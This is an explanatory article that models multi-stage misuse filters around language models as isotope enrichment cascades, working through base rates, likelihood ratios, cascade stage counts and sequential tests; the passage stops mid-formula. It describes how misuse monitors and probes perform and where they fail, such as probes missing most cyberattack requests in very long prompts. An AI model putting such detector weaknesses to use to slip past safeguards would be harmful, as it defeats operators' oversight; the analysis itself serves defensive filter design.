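# Misuse filters as enrichment cascades: how many screening stages it takes to reach useful purity

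## Screening for rare misuse: the terms and the arithmetic

A misuse filter is a set of checks that a company places around a large language model to find users who want help with something dangerous or forbidden, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The checks run on what the user sends, on what the model writes back, or on both together. Companies also train the model to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway, and the filter is meant to catch those cases. When the filter flags an exchange (a user's message and the model's answer), the company stops the answer, sends the exchange to a slower and better check, switches to a weaker model, or closes the account.

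Many of these filters have several stages, each a screening step that passes some items on and lets the rest go. They resemble an isotope enrichment plant, which starts with material containing very little of the wanted isotope, raises the concentration slightly at each stage, and reaches high purity after many stages. Misuse is also rare in a chatbot's traffic, and no single check separates it cleanly.

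### What a stage can be

The simplest stage is a rule, such as a list of forbidden words or a list of digital fingerprints ("hashes") of known files. Rules still catch a lot where the forbidden material circulates in copies. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from hash matches, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. A classifier for images that were on no list accounted for 2,018. Rules take little computation and are easy to audit, but they are poor at catching anything new. A word list for explosives will also flag chemistry students and miss a reworded request.

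An activation probe is a small classifier, in the simplest case a weighted sum, that turns a language model's activations into a score for harm. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The model has already computed them, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes roughly matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes can fail badly on text unlike their training data. In the same tests, a plain linear probe missed 14% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A redesigned probe missed only 3% in the very long prompts.

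A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Developers don't give it the written policy, so it has to infer the boundary between the two from thousands of examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. They therefore have to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

A prompted language model is given the policy as text in its prompt and reasons about whether the exchange breaks it, so developers can change the rules by editing a document. This reasoning takes computing time, and OpenAI reported that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of compute in some of its launches. The detector that uses more compute is not always more accurate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a text monitor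 built on the language model Kimi K3, at a setting that flags at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. However, the probe had the advantage of training on over a million labelled passages, many of them from the researchers' own attack generator.

In the last stage, human reviewers can weigh a user's history and plausible purpose. They cannot check every response to millions of users before it is sent, so they work afterward on the cases that the automated stages escalate.

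### Rates, odds and a worked example

If 100 out of a million exchanges are misuse, the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse, is 0.01%. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the misuse, and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the harmless traffic. It then flags 95 misuse exchanges and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Purity, the share of flagged exchanges that are misuse, is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

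Odds make the same calculation easier to follow through several stages. The odds of misuse in a stream are the ratio of misuse items to harmless ones, here 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A flag changes them by a fixed factor:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For this filter it is 95, so a flag raises the odds that a person is guilty from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. Despite this large improvement, the filter still flags about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one.

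Lowering the false alarm rate improves purity far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise purity only from 0.94% to 0.99%, whereas a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to almost 9%. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a hypothetical small computer site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that never missed would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

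A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is at least the right order of magnitude for common kinds of abuse, though serious attempts at a biological weapon must be far rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. That figure counts bad answers by the model, not attempts by users, and an automatic labeller produced it. A labeller with a false alarm rate of just 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten false cases per 100,000 turns, so rates this low are hard to measure.

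Published test results can hide the problem, because test sets usually contain a lot of misuse. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that catches 78.6% of harmful requests when its threshold allows it to flag 5% of safe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. On a test set that is half misuse, its flags would be 94% pure. At a base rate of 1% they would be 14% pure, and at 1 in 10,000 about 0.16%. For this reason *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports precision (another word for purity) at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as on its balanced test set. Even 1% is too high for a general chatbot. Summary scores can also mislead. In the *Iris Content Guard* comparison, a DeepSeek model almost tied with the classifier on F1, which combines recall and purity, but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests when flagging 5% of safe ones.

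Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block although they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by a formula that weights the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this formula still counts one missed attack as much as about a thousand false alarms.

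A filter's false alarm rate also depends on which harmless items it screens. Some are look-alikes, which closely resemble misuse, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach worked. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of look-alikes. Its recall was 91%, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is misuse rather than ordinary traffic by about 300, and the odds that it is misuse rather than a look-alike by between six and seven. Any single figure for the false alarm rate is an average over some mixture of the two kinds of harmless item.

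### How pure is pure enough

A purity of 0.9% sounds useless. Whether it is depends on what the flag triggers.

A flag that only sends the exchange to a more compute-intensive check can be wrong nearly every time, because a false alarm causes the user a short pause at most and uses some of the company's computing time. The key figure is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage sends to the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter at Anthropic that saved money even with an escalation rate of about 10%. At that rate, the first stage in the worked example would escalate 100,000 exchanges, of which at most 100 would be misuse, a purity of 0.1% or less.

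A user switched to a weaker model loses something, though not much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked and diverted to a less capable model, knowing that this would produce many false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. A revision in August 2026 cut the biology switches by about 85%. If the filter still caught all the real misuse it had caught before, its purity rose more than sixfold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the user sees a notice and can switch back, although the same message may trigger the filter again.

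An outright refusal leaves a harmless user with nothing. When filters refuse requests, companies tend to track the share of harmless requests refused. Anthropic reports cutting this share from 0.38% to 0.05% between two generations of its filter. At 0.05% and a recall of 95%, purity in the worked example would be about 16%. If misuse were a hundred times rarer, the same filter would have a purity of 0.2%. A company might well accept that purity to stop a bioweapon, but probably not to stop insults.

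Human review needs much higher purity, because reviewers start ignoring alarms before the money to review them runs out. Axelsson reckoned that with 100 false alarms and two real intrusions a day, purity is about 2% and "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". He thought that even 50 false alarms out of 100 would be intolerable. He didn't measure how security staff behave, but his judgement is easy to believe.

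An account ban is the harshest of these consequences, so it calls for the purest stream. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals amount to 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage measures purity, since many people never appeal and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as an unsupported location. Bans can also draw on more evidence than one flag. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and escalation across an account, and may send the account to manual review. Short of a ban, a model can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes.

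The demands below are rough judgements based on these costs, not company targets. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the whole filter needs at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| What a flag triggers | Plausible purity | Harmless items per real case | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costlier automated check | 0.1% | 999 | 10 |
| A switch to a weaker model | 1% | 99 | about 100 |
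| A refusal | 10% | 9 | about 1,100 |
| Human review | 50% | 1 | about 10,000 |
| An account ban | 99% | 0.01 | about 990,000 |

*Iris Content Guard*, with its ratio of 16, is good enough only for the top row. The rows below it need a better detector or more than one stage.

### Three ways to combine stages

Suppose a company has two filters, each with the 95% recall and 1% false alarm rate of the worked example. Suppose also that the filters are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an item is misuse or harmless, one filter's verdict gives no further information about the other's. Real filters are not quite independent in this way, but the assumption makes it easier to see what each design does.

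In confirmation in series, the design that resembles an enrichment plant, the company acts only if every stage flags the item. With two stages, the false alarm rates multiply, so both stages flag 1% of 1% of harmless traffic, or about 100 of the million exchanges. Misuse escapes if either stage misses it. The first stage misses 5 of the 100 real cases and the second misses about 5 more, which leaves 90 real cases among 190 flags, a purity of 47%.

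In any-layer blocking, a flag from any layer blocks the item. Only 5% of 5% of misuse gets past both filters, so recall rises to 99.75%. The false alarms add up to nearly 20,000 harmless exchanges, and purity falls to 0.5%. People often mean this design by "defence in depth", and it makes sense when a single miss could be a catastrophe, but adding layers lowers the purity of the flagged stream.

Deferral saves money by letting the cheap stage settle clear cases both ways and sending only the uncertain ones to the costly stage. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. An exchange below the lower threshold passes, one above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and a language model decides those in between. Total misses are those of the cheap stage below the lower threshold plus those of the costly stage in the middle band, and total false alarms are a similar sum,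 so neither error multiplies down across the whole stream. Accuracy can still improve if each detector handles the cases that suit it. Their probe, deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases, had a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

Deferral becomes confirmation in series if its upper threshold is so high that the first stage can never block anything by itself. It becomes any-layer blocking if its lower threshold is so low that the first stage can never clear anything by itself. Companies also combine the designs. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 filter sends a conversation onward if any one of several fast classifiers flags it, but blocks the answer only if a slower reasoning model agrees. Together, the fast classifiers keep misses down, and the reasoning model then removes false alarms.

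Of the three designs, only confirmation in series reduces false alarms multiplicatively, so only it could produce a pure stream by repeating a weak filter. One pass through a filter with a likelihood ratio of 16 takes the stream from one misuse item per 9,999 harmless ones to about one per 636. Does repeating this filter many times produce a pure stream?

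## How isotope plants build purity from a small separation per stage

Uranium enrichment shows that repeated separation can work even when each stage is far weaker than a classifier with a likelihood ratio of 16. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors use as fuel, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235. Each stage takes in uranium as a gas (the feed) and splits it into an enriched stream, with a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 than the feed, and a depleted stream, with a slightly lower one. Many stages connected in series form a cascade.

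### The separation factor

The odds in natural uranium are 0.711 to 99.289, or about 1 to 140. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, a guide for the Federation of American Scientists, define the strength of a stage by comparing the odds in its two outputs:

separation factor = odds in the enriched stream ÷ odds in the depleted stream

Other sources use "separation factor" for a different ratio. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the wartime uranium work, divides the odds after processing by the odds before it, which compares the enriched stream with the feed. If a stage has an enriched-to-depleted factor of 1.3 and moves its two outputs equally far from the feed in opposite directions, its enriched-to-feed factor is only √1.3, or 1.14. Confusing the two definitions can therefore throw off a stage count by a factor of two. The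 enriched-to-feed ratio corresponds to a filter's likelihood ratio, but "separation factor" here always means enriched to depleted.

In gaseous diffusion, the oldest large-scale method, the gas seeps through a porous barrier and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Smyth calculates the ideal factor as √(352 ÷ 349) = 1.0043, using the weights of the two kinds of uranium hexafluoride molecule. This holds when only a small fraction of the gas passes through the barrier. The gas left behind then hardly changes in composition, so both definitions give the same number.

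Centrifuges, which all plants now use, separate much more per stage. The European Nuclear Society's *Gas centrifuge process* gives an achievable separation factor of 1.25, and *Techno-economic Analysis of Light Isotope-enriched Elements for Lightweighting Applications* (2026) uses 1.5. This section uses 1.3 as an illustration.

Even a separation factor of 1.3 makes for a weak stage. It gives a uranium-235 atom a 53.3% chance of leaving in the enriched stream and a uranium-238 atom a 46.7% chance. At a factor of 1.0043, the chances are 50.05% and 49.95%. A misuse classifier with 50.05% recall and a 49.95% false alarm rate would be barely better than a coin toss.

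### The minimum number of stages

Like a filter's flag, a stage multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the separation factor, whatever the concentration. The resulting change in percentage depends on the starting concentration. Doubling the odds takes 1% to almost 2%, 50% to 67%, and 99% to only 99.5%. A cascade of N stages with the same separation factor multiplies the odds by that factor to the power N. Each stage therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, which is the logarithm of the separation factor.

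But a stage receives feed, not the depleted stream that the separation factor uses as its baseline. It's not obvious that each stage can contribute the full factor. It can in one limiting case, which engineers call total reflux, where the plant recycles everything and withdraws no product. Picture a line between two neighbouring stages. In steady operation, whatever crosses the line going up must be matched by an equal amount of the same composition coming down, or the upper part of the cascade would keep getting richer. So the enriched stream leaving the lower stage has the same odds as the depleted stream coming back from the upper one. The upper stage's enriched stream beats that by the full separation factor. Hence

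N = ln(product odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(separation factor)

Chemical engineers use the same formula for distillation columns and call it Fenske's equation (*Total Minimum and Optimum Reflux Ratios*, 2021). It gives the minimum number of stages, which no productive plant can reach because the formula assumes total reflux, where no product is withdrawn. Lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU describe this condition as "infinite energy". Plants do run at total reflux during startup, according to Whitaker's *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (1990), a training manual for international nuclear inspectors. Operators keep the product valve closed until the top of the cascade reaches the desired concentration.

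For reactor fuel at 4%, the product odds are 1 to 24, which is 5.8 times the starting odds of 1 to 140. The natural logarithm of 5.8 is about 1.76. At a separation factor of 1.0043, each stage adds 0.0043 to the logarithm of the odds, so the minimum is about 410 stages. At 1.3, each stage adds 0.262, so 7 are enough. The exact centrifuge factor makes little difference, since 1.25 would require 8 stages and 1.5 would require 5.

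Real cascades are longer. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 1,400 stages for diffusion to produce fuel enriched to 3–4%, and 10 to 20 for centrifuge cascades. Most of the extra stages come from how plants handle the depleted streams.

### Why the depleted stream goes back

The cut is the share of a stage's feed that leaves in the enriched stream. With a separation factor of 1.3 and equal shifts up and down, the cut for natural uranium is about 47%. The depleted stream therefore carries away more than half of the material, including 46.7% of the uranium-235.

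In a simple cascade, the plant discards every depleted stream. Fourteen stages with a separation factor of 1.3 would raise natural uranium to 4.3% uranium-235, but each stage would pass on only 53.3% of the uranium-235 it received, so about one atom in 6,700 would reach the end. A simple cascade using diffusion would need about 820 stages and would lose half the uranium-235 at each one, so less than one atom in 10²⁴⁶ would reach the end.

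Barzashka and Oelrich explain in *Enrichment Cascades* that almost all plants therefore recycle. Each stage usually sends its enriched stream up to the next stage and its depleted stream down to the one before. The depleted stream is reused because, as Smyth explains, material rejected by a high stage has lost some uranium-235 but is still too rich to waste. Fresh uranium enters partway along the cascade. The stages above that point enrich it, and the stages below strip out more of the uranium-235 before the remainder leaves as waste, or "tails".

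Each atom then takes a random walk. A uranium-235 atom that goes down at one stage again has a 53.3% chance of going up at the stage below. It keeps moving until it leaves at the top or the bottom. Small differences in the chance of going up at each stage become large differences in where the atoms end up. In a cascade that makes 4% fuel and leaves tails at 0.25%, about 69% of the uranium-235 leaves at the top, compared with 12% of the uranium-238. The plant uses 8.1 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of fuel.

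### The ideal cascade

At the entrance to each stage, recycling mixes the enriched stream from below with the depleted stream from above. If their concentrations differ, the mixing undoes some of the separation the plant has just achieved. At total reflux they differ by a whole separation factor, which is one reason the shortest possible cascade is so wasteful.

An ideal cascade mixes only streams of the same concentration. Borisevich, Sulaberidze and Wood (2003), in *The Theory of Isotope Separation in Cascades*, credit the concept to Cohen's *The theory of isotope separation* (1951). With a separation factor of 1.3, the first enriching stage splits natural uranium, at 0.711%, into streams at 0.810% and 0.624%. The next stage splits the 0.810% stream into streams at 0.922% and 0.711%. The 0.711% stream has the same concentration as natural uranium, so it can join the fresh feed without loss.

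For the streams to match like this at every stage, each stage must raise the odds in its enriched stream by the same factor as it lowers them in its depleted stream. The two factors multiply to give the separation factor, so each is the square root of the separation factor, as *No-Mix and Ideal Separation Cascades* also states. A step up the cascade therefore multiplies the odds by √1.3 instead of 1.3. Because the logarithm of √1.3 is half that of 1.3, the ideal cascade needs twice the minimum number of stages.

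The table gives the stage counts for 4% fuel. The diffusion figures are rounded to the nearest ten, and the others are rounded up to the next whole stage.

| Separation factor | Minimum, from natural uranium | Ideal cascade, from natural uranium | Ideal cascade, including stripping to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0043 | 410 | 820 | 1,310 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| 1.3 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

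The last column comes close to the stage counts that the World Nuclear Association gives for real plants. Diffusion plants also fall short of the ideal factor of 1.0043. Getting near it would mean letting only a little gas through each barrier, and the plant would then be too large and use too much power, according to Integrated Publishing's training handbook *Separation Factor*. Letting about half the gas through works best in production. For 3% fuel with the same tails, Whitaker plots hundreds of stages at a factor of 1.004 and about ten at 1.5. At 1.5, the formula gives a minimum of 7 stages and 12 for an ideal cascade.

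An ideal cascade also tapers towards both ends. In the 14-stage example, the stage where natural uranium enters processes about 78 kilograms for each kilogram of product, while the last stage processes only about 2. Much of the material in the lower stages is moving back down, and little of it reaches the top. A single centrifuge handles only a small flow, so plants put many side by side in the wide stages and fewer in the narrow ones.

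A square cascade has the same number of machines in every stage. It is simpler, but it mixes streams of different purity, so engineers rarely use one alone. They often approximate an ideal cascade's taper by joining several square sections. Barzashka and Oelrich say that no real cascade is quite ideal, partly because machines differ slightly and a stage can't contain a fraction of a machine.

An ideal cascade, which never mixes unlike streams, isn't always the most efficient design. Borisevich and colleagues find that it needs the least total flow when each stage shifts its two outputs equally, even if the separation factor is large. When the shifts are unequal, avoiding all mixing can take over 50% more flow than the best available design. Avoiding mixing is therefore a good rule for near-symmetric stages, but it doesn't apply to every kind of separator.

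### What separative work measures

A stage count leaves out how much material each stage has to handle. Separative work combines the amount of material with the degree of separation. It gives each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends on its concentration x, written as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The separative work is the total value of the product and the tails minus the value of the feed. When masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units, or SWU.

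The formula looks arbitrary, and its history does little to explain it. *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) traces it to an unpublished 1941 paper by the physicist Paul Dirac and to 1942 work by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. Fuchs and Peierls started from entropy, a measure of how mixed the isotopes are, and divided by x(1 − x), reasoning that effort is useful only on pairs of unlike molecules. Bernstein objects that a centrifuge works on individual particles, not pairs, and admits that he can't explain the reasoning because he doesn't understand it.

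We can avoid this difficulty by requiring a stage to do the same separative work whatever the concentration x of its feed, since the machine runs the same way regardless. Let ε be the separation factor minus 1, and assume it is small. A stage that divides its feed in half raises the concentration of one half by about εx(1 − x)/2 and lowers the other by the same amount. For a small shift, the gain in value per kilogram is half the second derivative of V times the square of the shift. The concentration cancels out if the second derivative is 1 ÷ (x²(1 − x)²), and integrating that twice gives the formula for V. The stage then gains ε²/8 for each kilogram it processes. Borisevich and colleagues give the same expression.

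Halving ε doubles the number of stages but, because of the square, quadruples the total material they must process. Producing a kilogram of 4% fuel with tails at 0.25% takes about 5.8 SWU. At a separation factor of 1.0043, each kilogram passing through a stage contributes only about 2.3 millionths of an SWU, so the stages must process about 2,500 tonnes in total, counting the same uranium each time it passes through a stage. At a factor of 1.3, the total is about 680 kilograms.

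The price of enrichment depends on both the separative work required and the energy used to do it. The World Nuclear Association reports that diffusion used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and modern centrifuges use about 50. A plant can save separative work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but it then needs more natural uranium. A kilogram of 5% fuel takes 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kilograms of natural uranium if the tails contain 0.20% uranium-235, but 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms if they contain 0.25%. The better choice depends on the prices of uranium and enrichment.

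### Why the gains compound

None of this arithmetic would work without two physical facts.

Every uranium-238 atom has the same mass, so every one has the same 46.7% chance of going up at a stage with a factor of 1.3. If some uranium-238 atoms behaved like uranium-235, they would rise through the cascade with it, and the odds would stop improving once those atoms made up most of the remaining impurity.

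Chance also acts independently at each stage. Smyth calls diffusion and similar processes "statistical methods" because they depend on average behaviour. The light molecules are faster on average, but more than 49% of them are no faster than the median heavy molecule. A heavy molecule may get through a barrier because it happened to be moving fast. Collisions soon change its speed, so at the next barrier it has no better chance than any other heavy molecule.

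Stacking identical sieves separates sand no better than using one, because a grain small enough to pass through the first will pass through all the others. Harmless chatbot requests that resemble misuse might behave more like the sand than the uranium, in which case repeating the same filter would not remove them.

### A third isotope

Natural uranium also contains uranium-234, about 0.0054% by weight in Whitaker's manual. This isotope is lighter than uranium-235, so the cascade concentrates it even more strongly. Barzashka and Oelrich note that enrichment calculations usually ignore uranium-234.

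A rough estimate of uranium-234 enrichment assumes that the logarithm of the separation factor between two isotopes is proportional to their difference in mass, which is nearly true for diffusion. In the ideal cascade that makes 4% fuel with 0.25% tails, about 83% of the uranium-234 then leaves at the top, compared with 69% of the uranium-235. The concentration of uranium-234 rises almost sevenfold, to about 0.037%, and the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 falls from about 132 in natural uranium to about 109 in the fuel. Adding enriching stages would make this contamination worse, because the stages favor lighter isotopes and uranium-234 is the lightest of the three.

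The third isotope also generally prevents engineers from fully following the rule against mixing. They can match two streams in their ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, but the streams generally still differ in uranium-234. Borisevich and colleagues therefore analyse cascades that match the ratio of one chosen pair of isotopes and leave the others unmatched.

Uranium-234 causes little trouble, but uranium recovered from used fuel also contains uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons and, being lighter than uranium-238, collects in the enriched stream too. The operators of the Dutch Borssele reactor compensate by using recycled fuel at 4.6% uranium-235 instead of the usual 4.4%, according to the World Nuclear Association. In principle, a laser tuned to excite only uranium-235 would leave the other isotopes behind, though nobody has yet demonstrated this on recycled uranium.

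## The same arithmetic for classifiers with independent errors

A misuse filter splits traffic much as a centrifuge splits gas. Flagged exchanges are the enriched stream, and released ones are the depleted stream. The likelihood ratio corresponds to a plant's enriched-to-feed ratio, and the separation factor corresponds to what medical statisticians call the diagnostic odds ratio. Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, define it as the odds of disease among people who test positive divided by the odds among people who test negative.

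| In a plant | Centrifuge stage | In a filter | Classifier from the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that uranium-235 goes up | 53.3% | Recall | 95% |
| Chance that uranium-238 goes up | 46.7% | False alarm rate | 1% |
| Enriched-to-feed ratio | 1.14 | Likelihood ratio | 95 |
| Separation factor | 1.3 | Diagnostic odds ratio | about 1,900 |

A centrifuge that shifts its two outputs equally has a separation factor equal to the square of its enriched-to-feed ratio, so either number gives the stage count. Classifiers usually shift their two outputs unequally, and the corresponding measures, the diagnostic odds ratio and the positive likelihood ratio, can then rank them differently. Glas and colleagues compare three scans for the spread of ovarian cancer. Ultrasound had the lowest diagnostic odds ratio, 31, against 77 for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). But a positive ultrasound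 multiplied the odds of disease by 10, and a positive MRI scan by only 4.8. MRI had the higher diagnostic odds ratio because its negative results were very reliable. Ultrasound is the stronger stage for building a pure stream of positives, so the stage count for a filter has to be calculated from the positive likelihood ratio.

### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

When stages are conditionally independent, their recalls multiply and so do their false alarm rates. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply too, for any number of stages:

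final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of stage 1 × … × likelihood ratio of stage N

With identical stages, taking logarithms gives the number needed:

N = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

This is the formula for an ideal cascade, where each step up is also worth one enriched-to-feed ratio.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to software that attacks a language model and then judges whether each attack worked. In its example, 5% of attacks succeed. A crude pattern-matching scorer has 90% recall and a 30% false alarm rate, so only 14% of the successes it reports are real. A judge with 85% recall and a 10% false alarm rate then checks what the scorer flagged, which raises purity to 57%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the scorer flags 330 and the judge leaves 67. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured,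 and the final purity depends heavily on the high base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same two stages would reach a purity of about 0.25%.

### Fourteen weak stages or two strong ones

At that base rate the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the stages must multiply the odds by 9,999 to reach 50% purity. The table assumes confirmation in series, with 95% recall at every stage. The counts are for a million exchanges, 100 of them misuse.

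| Likelihood ratio per stage | False alarm rate per stage | Stages needed | Misuse kept | Harmless items flagged | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.5% | 14 | 49% | 30 | 62% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 4 | 81% | 81 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.95% | 2 | 90% | 90 | 50% |

Weak stages compound when their errors are independent. A detector that flags almost half of all harmless traffic leaves only 30 false alarms in a million after 14 independent repetitions. *Iris Content Guard*, with a likelihood ratio of 16, would need four stages with independent errors and reach a purity of 86%.

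Each stage also loses some of the misuse. Four stages with the 78.6% recall of *Iris Content Guard* would keep only 38% of it. Fourteen stages with 95% recall would lose more than half, because each stage releases a twentieth of the misuse that reaches it and no later stage recovers it. An enrichment plant feeds each stage's rejects to the stage below, so it can deliver 69% of its uranium-235 even though each stage passes on only 53.3%.

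To keep 90% of misuse through 14 stages, each stage needs a recall of 0.9^(1/14), or about 99.25%. With a likelihood ratio of 2, it can still flag 49.6% of harmless traffic. This is a stronger detector than its likelihood ratio suggests, with a diagnostic odds ratio of about 134, compared with 21 at 95% recall. A detector that is weak in both directions can't meet this requirement, because each stage must clear half of all harmless traffic while almost never clearing misuse.

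*Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) gives an example of such a detector. A medical marker with an odds ratio of 3 and a 10% false alarm rate finds only 25% of cases, which makes it "a very poor classification tool". A separation factor of 3 would be excellent in a centrifuge. In a filter, 11 such stages would reach 50% purity but keep only about one misuse item in four million.

### Screening the released traffic again

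The most direct way to imitate an enrichment plant is to put the released traffic through the filter again. The 14-stage filter finds 49 of the 100 misuse items. A second run finds about 25 of the remaining 51, and a third finds about 13 more, for a total of 87. Each extra run also adds about 30 false alarms, so purity falls from 62% to 55% and then to 49%. This modest loss of purity is worth accepting because recall nearly doubles.

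The arithmetic depends on each run's errors being independent of the others'. A deterministic classifier run twice on the same text gives the same result, so later runs need different detectors or new evidence, such as what the user did next.

Re-screening can also come too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that nobody can recall data once it has been stolen. Re-screening the next day can justify closing an account, but by then the user has already read the answer.

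### Adding scores instead of gating

When every stage in a series must confirm a flag, a single clear verdict releases an item no matter how many other stages flagged it. With 95% recall and a 47.5% false alarm rate, a flag doubles the odds of misuse and a clear verdict divides them by 10.5. The gated filter releases an item with 13 flags and one clear verdict, even though its odds of misuse are about 1 to 13, hundreds of times the starting odds.

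The alternative is to run all the detectors and add up their evidence. Each flag adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the item's score, each "clear" verdict subtracts the appropriate amount, and the filter acts if the total is high enough. When all the detectors have the same error rates, this amounts to counting votes. A filter that runs 20 of these detectors and acts when at least 18 flag the item catches 92% of misuse at a purity of 51%. Its recall is almost double that of the gated design, which uses six fewer detectors and tolerates no misses. A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 implies that no other rule using the same 20 verdicts could catch more misuse at the same false alarm rate.

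Simple addition overcounts evidence that detectors share. Logistic regression, which estimates the weights from labelled cases, can correct for some of this. Glas and colleagues describe a model that adds up signs of an irregular heartbeat. Palpitations multiply the odds by 3.0 and shortness of breath by 2.2, but these figures hold only in combination with the model's other items. Doctors who add another test have to estimate all the weights again.

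Adding scores uses more computation than gating. In the gated design, each stage clears half the harmless traffic that reaches it, so a harmless exchange goes through 1.9 checks on average, while the vote requires 20 checks on every exchange.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described the sequential probability ratio test, which avoids most of those checks. The test keeps a running product of likelihood ratios. It accepts one hypothesis when the product rises above an upper threshold, accepts the other when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation.

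For the detectors above, reasonable thresholds are 10,000 for flagging an exchange and 1/20 for releasing it. One clear verdict no longer releases an exchange, but two among the first four checks do. Working through the possible sequences gives a recall of about 98%, a purity of about 60%, and an average of 4.6 checks per harmless exchange. The sequential test therefore beats the 20-detector vote on both recall and purity with less than a quarter of the checks. But a few ambiguous exchanges need more than 20 checks, so the company must have more detectors in reserve.

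Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof applies to independent observations with known error rates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to estimate how much text it takes to tell a better language model from a worse one. It acknowledges that language breaks the independence assumption, because a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a score for each step of an AI agent's task to test whether the task will end in a correct answer. It defines the two hypotheses over whole sequences of scores, so the scores can depend on one another. This requires learning the probabilities of sequences from examples, which is harder than measuring one recall and one false alarm rate.

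A plant that recycles its depleted streams works like Wald's test. The odds that an atom is uranium-235 rise by a factor of 1.14 each time it goes up a stage and fall by the same factor each time it goes down. The atom leaves when it reaches the top or the bottom, so the product and tails concentrations correspond to the test's two thresholds. A conventional filter has no downward steps because the first "clear" verdict ends the test.

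### How many weak opinions it takes

For large numbers of checks, the Chernoff–Stein lemma gives the best possible exchange between checks and false alarms. If the filter must hold its recall at some fixed level below 100%, each further independent check can divide the false alarm rate by about e^D, where

D = recall × ln(recall ÷ false alarm rate) + (1 − recall) × ln((1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate))

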